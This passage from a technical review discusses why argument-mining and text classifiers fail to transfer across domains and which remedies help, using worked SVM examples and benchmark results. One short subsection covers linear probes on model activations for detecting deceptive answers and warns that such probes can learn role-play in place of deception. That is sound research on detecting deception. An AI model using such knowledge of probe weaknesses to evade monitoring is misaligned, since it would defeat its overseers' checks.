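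The transfer scores alone are weak evidence for this. A model that scores 0.57 when guessing scores 0.5 can't lose much, whatever it relies on. The results within datasets are more convincing because those scores were high enough to fall further. The best model's score dropped by only 0.07 on average, and on one dataset of medical abstracts it dropped from 0.89 to 0.87. Even so, a content word isn't always a topical word. "Increase" and "easily" remained after the deletion in the example above, and a verb such as "prove" could indicate an argument on any subject.

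Models can also fail on new datasets when they rely on function words instead of topic vocabulary. In one dataset, arguments in online debates were identified by five markers, including "so", "if" and "but". Models trained on it scored up to 0.96 within the dataset, but no more than 0.59 once the markers were removed and no more than 0.63 on other datasets. Although "if" and "but" occur everywhere, relying on such words didn't make the models general, because the other datasets didn't define arguments by them.

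WRAP was designed for tweets, and some of its advantage may come from familiarity with them rather than a better grasp of arguments. On the one dataset of tweets, it scored 0.76 after training on the 16 others, while the general-purpose models scored between 0.55 and 0.65.

Training on 16 datasets raised every model's mean score by 0.05 to 0.08. This fits the calculation with "therefore", in which a general cue gets more weight when the topical words vary between examples. But using 16 datasets also increased the amount of training data, so the gain may not come entirely from variety. After this training, BERT and RoBERTa lost 0.03 when the function words were removed, which suggests that they used those words a little more than before. The gains were uneven. On a mixed collection covering 123 topics, the best jointly trained models scored 0.73, close to the 0.76 of a model trained on that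 collection. On computer graphics papers they scored only 0.59, compared with 0.84 for a model trained on those papers.

Feger and colleagues didn't test an n-gram SVM, so we can't tell from their results how much pretraining helped. The closest comparison is Daxenberger and colleagues' linear classifier, which averaged 0.559 when it used single words to find claims in unfamiliar datasets. BERT scored slightly higher, at 0.58, but the two studies used different datasets, labels and class proportions.

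### Different definitions of an argument

The 17 datasets define "argument" differently. Most label claims, but some of these define a claim as a conclusion and others as a stance on an issue. One of the remaining datasets labels a software comparison such as "We chose MySQL over PostgreSQL primarily because it scales better" as argumentative. A model that had learned one definition perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on some examples labeled under another.

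Feger and colleagues accept that this accounts for part of the drop. In their results, models correctly identified 56% of arguments and 74% of non-arguments (calculated from their averages across all models), and they see this difference as a sign of conflicting definitions. It could equally be a sign of missing cues, because a model that has learned to recognise arguments by certain words might label a sentence without those words as a non-argument.

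Touché's 2026 competition makes it easier to separate the two explanations. The organisers had 340 tweets labelled three times, once by the original rules for tweets, once by the rules for the student essays and once by the rules for the US presidential debates. Entrants could train on the essays and debates but not on the tweets. If only definitions mattered, a model trained on essays should do as well on tweets labelled by the essay rules as it does on essays. The table gives macro F1 for four of the eight entries.

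| System | Essays | Tweets, essay rules | Debates | Tweets, debate rules | Tweets, original rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-27B with refined prompts | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Pipeline using GPT-5.2 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The fine-tuned models lost 0.09 to 0.17 when the text changed and the rules stayed the same, so differing definitions can't fully explain the drop. They lost more under the original rules for tweets, which suggests that definitions also matter. However, the sample of 340 tweets is small, and the mix of labels may differ between the columns, which affects macro F1.

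### Prompted and fine-tuned large language models

Mistral-7B has 7 billion parameters, far more than BERT. When fine-tuned, it had the best average score of any entry on the ten datasets available for training (0.81) but the worst on the tweets (0.59). The GPT-5.2 pipeline scored lower on the ten datasets (0.73) but higher on the tweets (0.80). Gemma-2-27B, whose developers improved the instructions after studying its errors, scored 0.75 on the ten datasets and 0.78 on the tweets.

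A larger model therefore doesn't avoid the problem if researchers fine-tune it on a few datasets. Prompting it with a description of the task seems much safer, probably because this doesn't change the model's weights to fit accidental patterns in the labelled data. But the entries can't settle this, because the prompted models were larger than the fine-tuned ones and the systems used context and annotation guidelines differently. Both fine-tuned entries also had information from the guidelines, so access to a definition wasn't enough to make them transfer.

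These results concern single sentences. For support and attack between two texts, the best comparison with older classifiers is in *Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?* by Gorur, Rago and Toni (2024). They gave several open models four fixed examples of support and attack, then a new pair to label. Their best model, a compressed version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, had a macro F1 of 75 out of 100 across ten datasets. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa on each dataset separately and chose the version that did best on the others. That version was trained on a dataset of more than 130,000 pairs from the debate website Kialo, and it scored 68.

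These averages count the attack score as zero for a dataset that contains only support pairs, and RoBERTa's average leaves out Kialo. On the eight datasets for which both models have a score for each label, Llama 2 averages 78 and RoBERTa 72. Cocarascu and colleagues used most of the same datasets, and their best average scores on unfamiliar data were 50.3 for the linear SVM and 53.7 for BERT. RoBERTa's much higher score may therefore come as much from the size and variety of the Kialo debates as from the model.

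Llama 2 compares well with an SVM trained for the test domain. On student essays, it scored 94 for support and 52 for attack, though none of its four examples came from essays. The SVM that Stab and Gurevych trained on hundreds of essays scored 94.7 for support and 41.3 for attack, the harder label. The comparison is inexact because the sets of test pairs weren't identical and the SVM had features from only one of the two statements.

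This is good evidence that large language models can transfer where word features fail, but it doesn't prove that they identify the support relation. Most of the datasets had been public for years and may have been in Llama 2's pretraining data. Touché's organisers made new test labels partly to reduce this risk. The task was also easier than most real ones, because every pair was either support or attack. A model could do well by detecting whether two texts agree, without detecting whether one gives a reason for the other.

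Deciding whether any relation exists can be much harder. *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored very low on this task in student writing, under every prompt setting. It labelled most pairs as related, and the paper suggests that it applied a broader definition of a relation than the dataset's. As with SICK, a low score can reflect the dataset's definition as well as the model's ability.

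Prompting newer models has not made the task easy. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on 46 tasks from 33 argument datasets. GPT-4.1 was the best at argument mining, with an average macro F1 of 0.60 when the prompt included four examples. That average covers finding the boundaries of arguments as well as classifying relations. Some other results were much better. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.91 at choosing which of two warrants connected a reason to a claim, a step that is left unstated and that no surface feature of the argument records.

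Ajjour and colleagues also fine-tuned eight models on all the tasks but one and tested them on the one left out. On judging how similar two arguments are, the 22-billion-parameter version of Mistral scored 0.47 after this training and 0.64 after training on the task itself. On recognising personal attacks, the two scores differed by only 0.02. This experiment tests transfer between tasks, where the question changes along with the text, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model relied on domain vocabulary.

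Fine-tuning still has a clear advantage when a model will only be used on data like its training data. According to *From Argument Components to Graphs*, fine-tuned large language models now achieve the best results on standard argument datasets. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B also came first under those conditions, but it fell to last place on the tweets. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which covers models up to GPT-5.2, treats it as an open question how closely such models can reproduce human judgements of argument relations.

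### Linear classifiers on a model's activations

Researchers can also leave a language model unchanged and train a linear classifier on its activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a text. One use is to detect whether a statement is true or a model's answer is deceptive. The score is again w·h + b, but h is a vector of activations instead of n-gram counts. If the model has processed two statements together, h can represent how they are related, so the classifier avoids the limits of additive word features.

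A classifier trained on a language model's activations still gets its weights from labelled examples, and it can learn the wrong property from them. For example, the training data might consist of statements such as "Paris is in France", labelled true, and "Paris is in Spain", labelled false. The activations may contain one signal for truth and another for whether the city and country usually occur together. Both signals fit every training example, and both would still fit if more cities were added. They give different answers for "Paris is not in France", which is false even though the names usually occur together. A classifier that had learned the association would get most such negated sentences wrong, but testing it on a random split of the original statements wouldn't reveal the problem.

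Data on deception can have the same weakness. If all the deceptive answers come from role-playing prompts and all the honest ones from quiz questions, a classifier can learn to recognise role-play instead of deception. Testing it on honest role-play and deceptive quiz answers would show which it had learned.

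## Ways to make classifiers transfer, and what each gains

Honest role-play and deceptive quiz answers would be as useful for training a classifier as for testing one, because a classifier trained on them could no longer treat role-play as a sign of deception. Other remedies change the features or the learning algorithm instead of the data. Each remedy helps with only some of the causes of poor transfer, which include missing vocabulary, cues whose meaning changes, and features that can't represent a relation.

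### Masking topical words

The most direct way to stop a classifier from learning topical words is to hide them. Text distortion, which Stamatatos proposed for identifying authors, keeps the most common words of the language and replaces the others with asterisks. "The infection has cleared, so the patient can go home" might become "The \*\*\* has \*\*\*, so the \*\*\* can go home".

In the earlier example, where each training text had ten topical words and only one text contained "therefore", the SVM gave "therefore" a weight of only 0.095. If a single symbol replaces every topical word, the two texts differ only in "therefore", so its weight rises to 2, with a bias of −1. A text from a new domain that contains "therefore" then scores +1 instead of +0.048, and its topical words can't change the decision.

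Masking lowers accuracy within the domain, because many support pairs contain no connective and may look just like unrelated pairs once masked. The drop may be similar in size to one in the claim-detection experiments by Daxenberger and colleagues. Their syntax features, which also leave out most topical vocabulary, scored 4.5 points lower than single words within a domain and didn't score higher than them in new domains.

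Masking works better for identifying authors than for judging whether a premise supports a conclusion. In identifying authors, the topic is a distraction, and style remains visible in the common words. When the newspaper columnists swapped topics, features built on parts of speech were the least affected. In judging support, masking removes the evidence a reader would need. After masking, "She has a broken wrist; therefore, she has flu" is nearly identical to a sound argument of the same form.

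### Adding discourse markers

A program can also add general cues to a text instead of hiding domain-specific ones. A classifier that relies on markers like "however" and "therefore" will do poorly on text by writers who seldom use them. In *Cross-Genre Argument Mining*, Rocha, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to insert a marker before each statement, then gave the expanded text to a separate argument-mining model.

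Their example is a student's paragraph about advertising. The student wrote "however" before "it is not sufficient in itself", but used no marker before the next statement, that the product should also satisfy consumers' needs. The expanded version adds "furthermore" there. It also replaces the student's "in my opinion", which was a clearer sign of the essay's main claim, with "in fact". So the method can lose information in texts that already have good markers.

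Choosing the right marker requires some understanding of how the statements relate. To test this, Rocha and colleagues generated 600 short texts from templates. In one, the claim is "we should introduce carbon taxes". A premise about clean energy and climate change supports it, and a premise about strain on the economy attacks it. Replacing "introduce" with "abolish" reverses both relations, so the markers have to change too.

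BERT, which was meant to help argument mining transfer, chose a marker with the right argumentative function in 24% of cases without training for the task, and in 89% after fine-tuning on similar texts. The fine-tuning transferred poorly to texts with more statements. When BERT was fine-tuned only on texts with two statements, the figure was 45%, because the test also included texts with three.

The inserted markers improved the argument-mining model on some datasets but not on others, which Rocha and colleagues attribute to the markers' inconsistency and variability. A more basic limit is that an inserted "therefore" adds no new information to the text, so it can help only if the inserting model detects relations that the argument-mining model would miss. A "therefore" inserted between two unrelated statements gives the argument-mining model false evidence that they are related.

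### Replacing words with shared properties

To handle words missing from the training data, Mahabal, Baldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Text Classification with Few Examples using Controlled Generalization*, represent a word by the contexts and neighbouring words it has in a large collection of unlabelled text. "Milk", for instance, shares the context "gallon of …" with other liquids. They cite a finding that classifiers' accuracy fell by as much as 23.7% when the training and test texts had few words in common.

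A word has hundreds of such properties, and the labelled examples determine which ones the classifier uses. For news stories about grain, a property that "wheat" shares with maize and sorghum is useful, but one it shares with all living things is too broad.

In a sample of 320 newsgroup posts, only 18 came from a group about space. Some words in the sample, such as "apollo" and "rocket", occur near "Saturn V" on web pages. Such words appeared 11 times in the sample, 9 of them in the space posts. "Payload" and "space shuttle" also occur near "Saturn V" on web pages, but neither appeared in the sample. They appeared nine times in the test posts, always in the space group. An n-gram SVM trained on the sample would have given both terms a weight of zero.

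With little training data, a simple network using these properties did much better than BERT, but BERT did best with all the training data. These tests used new texts from the same sources, so they measured generalisation to new words rather than to new domains.

Properties like "occurs near Saturn V" are the right evidence for sorting posts by topic. But when the task is detecting support, they could lead a classifier that relies on one disease name to rely on all the others too, as word vectors can.

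### Comparing the parts of two statements

The method that Gemechu and Reed developed uses features of the relation itself. It divides each statement into four kinds of component:

- the target concept, which is what the statement is about
- the aspect, which is the angle from which it discusses the concept
- the opinion on the target concept
- the opinion on the aspect

Two statements from a 2016 US presidential debate show how the comparison works. In "we are losing our good jobs", the target concept is "we", the opinion is "are losing", and "jobs" is an aspect. In "our jobs are fleeing the country", the target concept is "our jobs" and the opinion is "are fleeing". The first statement's aspect matches the second's target concept, and both opinions are negative, so the method predicts support. If the concepts match but the opinions conflict, it predicts attack.

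A neural network first labels the words of each statement to find its components. A second program then measures how similar the target concept and aspect of one statement are to those of the other, in all four combinations. It counts a pair as similar if the score is above 0.4.

A third program classifies each opinion as positive or negative. This depends on context, since "taking our jobs" is bad and "taking our presents" may not be. The program looks for synonyms that fit the concept and aspect, such as "stealing" for jobs, and uses them as further evidence. It scored an F1 of 0.79 on a standard sentiment test, compared with 0.71 for a version with ordinary word vectors.

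The final classifier's only inputs are whether the components are similar and whether the opinions agree, disagree or are neutral. It predicts support, attack or no relation for each pair of statements, and the program links the statements into a graph. Matching an aspect of one statement with the target concept of another also gives the link a direction, because a premise often develops an aspect of its conclusion.

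This design avoids two problems of n-gram classifiers. Its final features contain no words, so the classifier can't assign a weight to "cancer". They also depend on both statements together, as the similarity kernels for word pairs did, so the proof about additive scores doesn't apply.

The table gives F1 scores for finding argument relations. The second column is for a method that compares whole statements, and the third is for the best earlier system in the comparison. The debate scores cover support only.

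| Corpus | Whole-statement similarity | Earlier system | Comparison of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays, within paragraphs | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Student essays, across the whole essay | 0.63 | – | 0.74 |
| Microtexts | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Presidential debate | 0.56 | – | 0.64 |

Comparing components was better than comparing whole statements by 0.08 to 0.15, but on the microtexts it beat the earlier system by only 0.01.

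Gemechu and Reed conclude that their approach works across very different corpora without modification, and suggest that it could lead to performance that doesn't depend on the domain. Their evaluation doesn't test this, because the training and test arguments came from the same source. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which means dividing a dataset into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine. (They also mention an 80/20 split, which doesn't fit ten folds.) They never trained on essays and tested on the debate.

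The scores of 0.79, 0.77 and 0.64 show that researchers can retrain the method on different kinds of text and get reasonable results, but not that a trained model transfers. Retraining also takes a lot of labelling, because it needs labelled components as well as labelled relations. The three corpora required nearly 15,000 component labels.

A trained model might transfer better than an n-gram SVM, but domain vocabulary can still cause errors in the earlier steps. Even within a corpus, the network's F1 for finding components ranged from 0.67 to 0.83, and its mistakes there caused errors in the relations. The similarity program gave "food" and "family" about the same score as "food" and "meal". It also handled pronouns poorly, because a word like "it" isn't similar to the noun it stands for.

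Two statements can also express the same opinion about the same concept without either supporting the other. "Camping is cheap" and "camping is fun" are both positive statements about camping, but neither is a reason to believe the other. Conversely, in the opening medical example, a normal temperature supports the claim that an infection has cleared, even though "temperature" and "infection" aren't similar concepts. The link between them is a medical fact that neither statement mentions.

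### Linking the vocabularies of two domains

Some remedies keep the word features and change how the classifier learns from them. Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira (2006), in *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning*, use unlabelled text from both domains to find words that play similar roles. Structural correspondence learning has four steps:

1. Choose pivots, which are features that are common in both domains and should relate to the label in the same way.
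2. For each pivot, train a linear classifier on the unlabelled text to predict from the other features whether the pivot occurs.
3. Put the weights of these classifiers side by side in a matrix and use singular value decomposition, a standard way of summarising a matrix, to reduce them to a small number of new features.
4. Add the new features to the original ones and train the final classifier on the labelled data as usual.

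Suppose the labelled reviews are about books, the new domain is kitchen appliances, and the pivots are "excellent" and "awful". In book reviews, "insightful" tends to occur with "excellent", and "dull" with "awful". In kitchen reviews, "sturdy" tends to occur with "excellent", and "leaky" with "awful". If these tendencies are equally strong, the third step produces a new feature that is +½ for "insightful" and "sturdy" and −½ for "dull" and "leaky".

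A hard-margin SVM trained on a positive book review containing only "insightful" and a negative one containing only "dull" assigns weights of +2/3 to "insightful", −2/3 to "dull" and +2/3 to the new feature. A kitchen review containing only "sturdy" then scores +1/3, although no labelled review contained that word. Without the new feature, it would score 0.

The penalty on large weights limits this benefit, because it spreads the weight between the new feature and the original words. Blitzer and colleagues therefore scaled up the new features until their average total size was five times that of the original ones. In this example, scaling raises the score for "sturdy" from 0.33 to 0.98.

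Their own experiment was on part-of-speech tagging. A tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* mistook "signal" for an adjective in the biomedical phrase "with normal signal transduction". In unlabelled biomedical abstracts, "signal" also occurs before "required", "from" and "for", as the nouns "investment", "buyouts" and "jail" do in the newspaper. Shared contexts like these can be used to correct the mistake.

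The method raised accuracy on biomedical text from 87.9% to 88.9%, using about 40,000 labelled newspaper sentences and 100,000 unlabelled sentences from each domain. On words missing from the labelled newspaper sentences, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 72.0%. Those words made up about 3,000 of the 13,000 in the test, so roughly 0.8 points of the 1.0-point gain came from missing vocabulary, the problem the method was designed for.

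Labelling some biomedical text helped far more than using unlabelled text. A tagger trained on only 500 labelled biomedical sentences was 94.5% accurate, and 96.1% accurate when it also used the predictions of the adapted newspaper tagger. Part of that advantage comes from two tags that apply to 1.8% of the biomedical test words. Those tags don't exist in the newspaper data, so a tagger trained on it always gets them wrong. But the rest of the advantage is much larger than the gain from unlabelled text.

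These tests measured accuracy only in the new domain. Accuracy in the original domain should drop only slightly, because the classifier keeps all its original features. The greater risk is choosing a pivot that means different things in the two domains. For example, "because" would look like a good pivot between photo captions and arguments, although it signals different labels in each.

Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira extended the method to sentiment in product reviews. *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Ziser and Reichart, 2016) replaced the linear steps with a neural network, which compresses the other features into a short vector and uses it to predict which pivots occur. BERT's pretraining is similar but on a much larger scale, since it predicts hidden words from the words around them. This may be one reason why BERT works well on text with new vocabulary.

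Making two domains more alike doesn't always help. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015) compares several adaptation methods on the Amazon reviews, using the 400 most frequent words as features. Three well-regarded methods (TCA, GFS and GFK) did worse than a classifier with no adaptation. With so few words, all of them frequent, there was probably little missing vocabulary to make up for. Bringing the domains closer can also discard information about the label, and the theoretical bound based on domain distance doesn't rule this out.

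### Separating general and domain-specific weights

When a word means different things in two domains, a classifier needs a way to give it two weights. Daumé (2009), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, does this by copying every feature before training. Each word gets a general version, a version for the original domain and a version for the new one. If x is the usual vector of counts and 0 is a vector of zeros, the new vectors are

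original domain: (x, x, 0)
new domain: (x, 0, x)

An ordinary SVM can then train on the labelled examples from both domains together. Its penalty on large weights determines how much of each word's weight goes to the general version.

Suppose a classifier with no bias term labels electronics and car reviews. "Excellent" is positive in both, so its general and domain-specific weights must add up to at least 1 in each domain. The weights with the smallest sum of squares are 2/3 for the general weight and 1/3 for each domain-specific weight. "Small" is positive for electronics and negative for cars, so a single weight couldn't classify it correctly in both. It gets a general weight of 0 and specific weights of +1 for electronics and −1 for cars.

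This method separates general cues from domain cues, which ordinary training on one domain can't do. But it needs labelled examples from the new domain, so a good result isn't strictly transfer. In principle, a researcher could train on several labelled domains and use only the general weights in an unlabelled one. Daumé always had labels for the test domain, so his results don't show how well that would work.

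An earlier model by Daumé and Marcu also separated general from domain-specific material, but it assigned each whole example to one or the other. Copying features lets a single text contain both kinds. It is also much simpler, and Daumé's program for it was ten lines long.

The table gives error rates in percent for several tasks in which a classifier labels each word of a text. "Pooled" means ordinary training on the labelled data from both sources.

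| Task and new domain | Other domains only | New domain only | Pooled | Copied features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, biomedical abstracts | 12.02 | 4.15 | 5.43 | 3.61 |
| Names, broadcast news | 4.98 | 2.37 | 2.29 | 1.98 |
| Names, telephone conversations | 2.08 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Phrases, one section of the Brown corpus (br-cg) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 4.16 | 4.90 |
| Phrases, another section (br-cm) | 3.57 | 6.59 | 3.14 | 4.89 |

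On the biomedical abstracts, training on the pooled newspaper and abstract data gave a higher error rate than training on the abstracts alone. The newspaper supplied 950,028 labelled words and the abstracts only 11,264, so the newspaper data dominated the learned weights. Giving each newspaper example less weight brought the error back down to 4.15%, which was no lower than training on the abstracts alone. Copying the features reduced the error below that level.

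The method did badly on the Brown corpus, a collection of American English from several genres. In both sections shown, it did worse than ignoring the new domain's labels. Daumé suggests that these sections were too similar to the other training data. When plentiful data from other domains already works better than the few labels from the new one, tripling the number of features probably does more harm than good.

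He found that the next best method overall changes the penalty instead of the features. It trains on the original domain to get weights wₛ, then trains new weights w on the new domain. An SVM would normally penalise the squared size of w, but this method penalises the squared distance between w and wₛ. A word that never occurs in the new labelled data therefore keeps its old weight instead of getting zero. This is useful when a general cue happens to be missing from a small sample, but the method equally preserves cues specific to the original domain.

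### Training on several domains

Training on labelled data from many domains gives general cues more weight, because topical words change between domains while general cues stay the same. Suppose each domain has ten topical words for each label and shares none of them with the other domains. By the earlier formula, the weight of the general cue "therefore" rises from 0.095 with one domain to 0.89 with sixteen, and a text whose only familiar word is "therefore" scores 0.44 instead of 0.048. Real domains share some vocabulary, though, and a cue common to all of them can still be accidental, like the annotators' habits in MultiNLI.

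Gains on real argument data have been modest. Joint training raised macro F1 by 0.05 to 0.08 when Feger and colleagues tried it in 2025. In Touché's 2026 competition, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B came last on the tweets despite having ten datasets to train on.

The method also loses some cues that are useful only within one domain, because the classifier has to work in all of them. In a small domain, the classifier may learn mostly from the larger ones, as the tagger for biomedical abstracts did. Conflicting labels make this worse, because no classifier can satisfy two definitions of an argument without knowing which dataset a text came from. Varied training also can't create a general cue where none exists, which may be why the SVM that Vogler and Pearl trained on both hotel reviews and interviews did little better than guessing on essays.

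### Revising examples to reverse the label

Researchers can also break the link between a domain cue and a label by editing individual texts. Kaushik and colleagues proposed counterfactual revision in 2020, asking people to edit texts just enough to reverse their labels. An editor might make a favourable film review unfavourable without changing the plot, actors or genre it mentions. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the revised texts did badly on the other set, while those trained on both did well on both.

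Suppose the original training data consist of {pizza, delicious}, labelled positive, and {sushi, bland}, labelled negative. A hard-margin SVM gives "pizza" and "delicious" weights of +½, and "sushi" and "bland" weights of −½. It would score a review consisting of "sushi" and an unfamiliar word of praise, such as "scrumptious", at −½.

The revised examples are {pizza, bland}, now negative, and {sushi, delicious}, now positive. After training on all four, the SVM gives "delicious" a weight of +1, "bland" −1, and both foods 0. Each food occurs equally often with each label, so its contributions cancel. The review with "sushi" and "scrumptious" now scores 0. The classifier no longer makes the mistake, but it still can't recognise the praise, because revision removes a misleading cue without adding missing vocabulary.

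Accuracy may fall on ordinary restaurant reviews if people in that town do prefer pizza, since the classifier no longer uses a correlation that helped there. Revision also takes more work than labelling, because someone has to rewrite every text, and the editors can introduce new artefacts. If they usually make a review negative by adding "not", the classifier may learn to rely on "not", much as BERT learned a new shortcut when the added entailment examples left out some sentence types.

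Counterfactual revision has a further problem with pairs of statements. "She has flu" supports "she probably has a fever", and an editor can remove the support by changing the first statement to "she has a broken wrist". Given "she has a broken wrist" and "she probably needs an X-ray", the same editor might change the first statement to "she has flu". Together, these pairs are good training examples because each word occurs with both labels.

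But the four pairs form the chessboard pattern, so no set of single-word weights can classify them all correctly. Adding such examples would remove the n-gram SVM's shortcut and leave it unable to fit the data. Features for word combinations would let it fit these four pairs, but only by memorising medical links that don't help with legal text.
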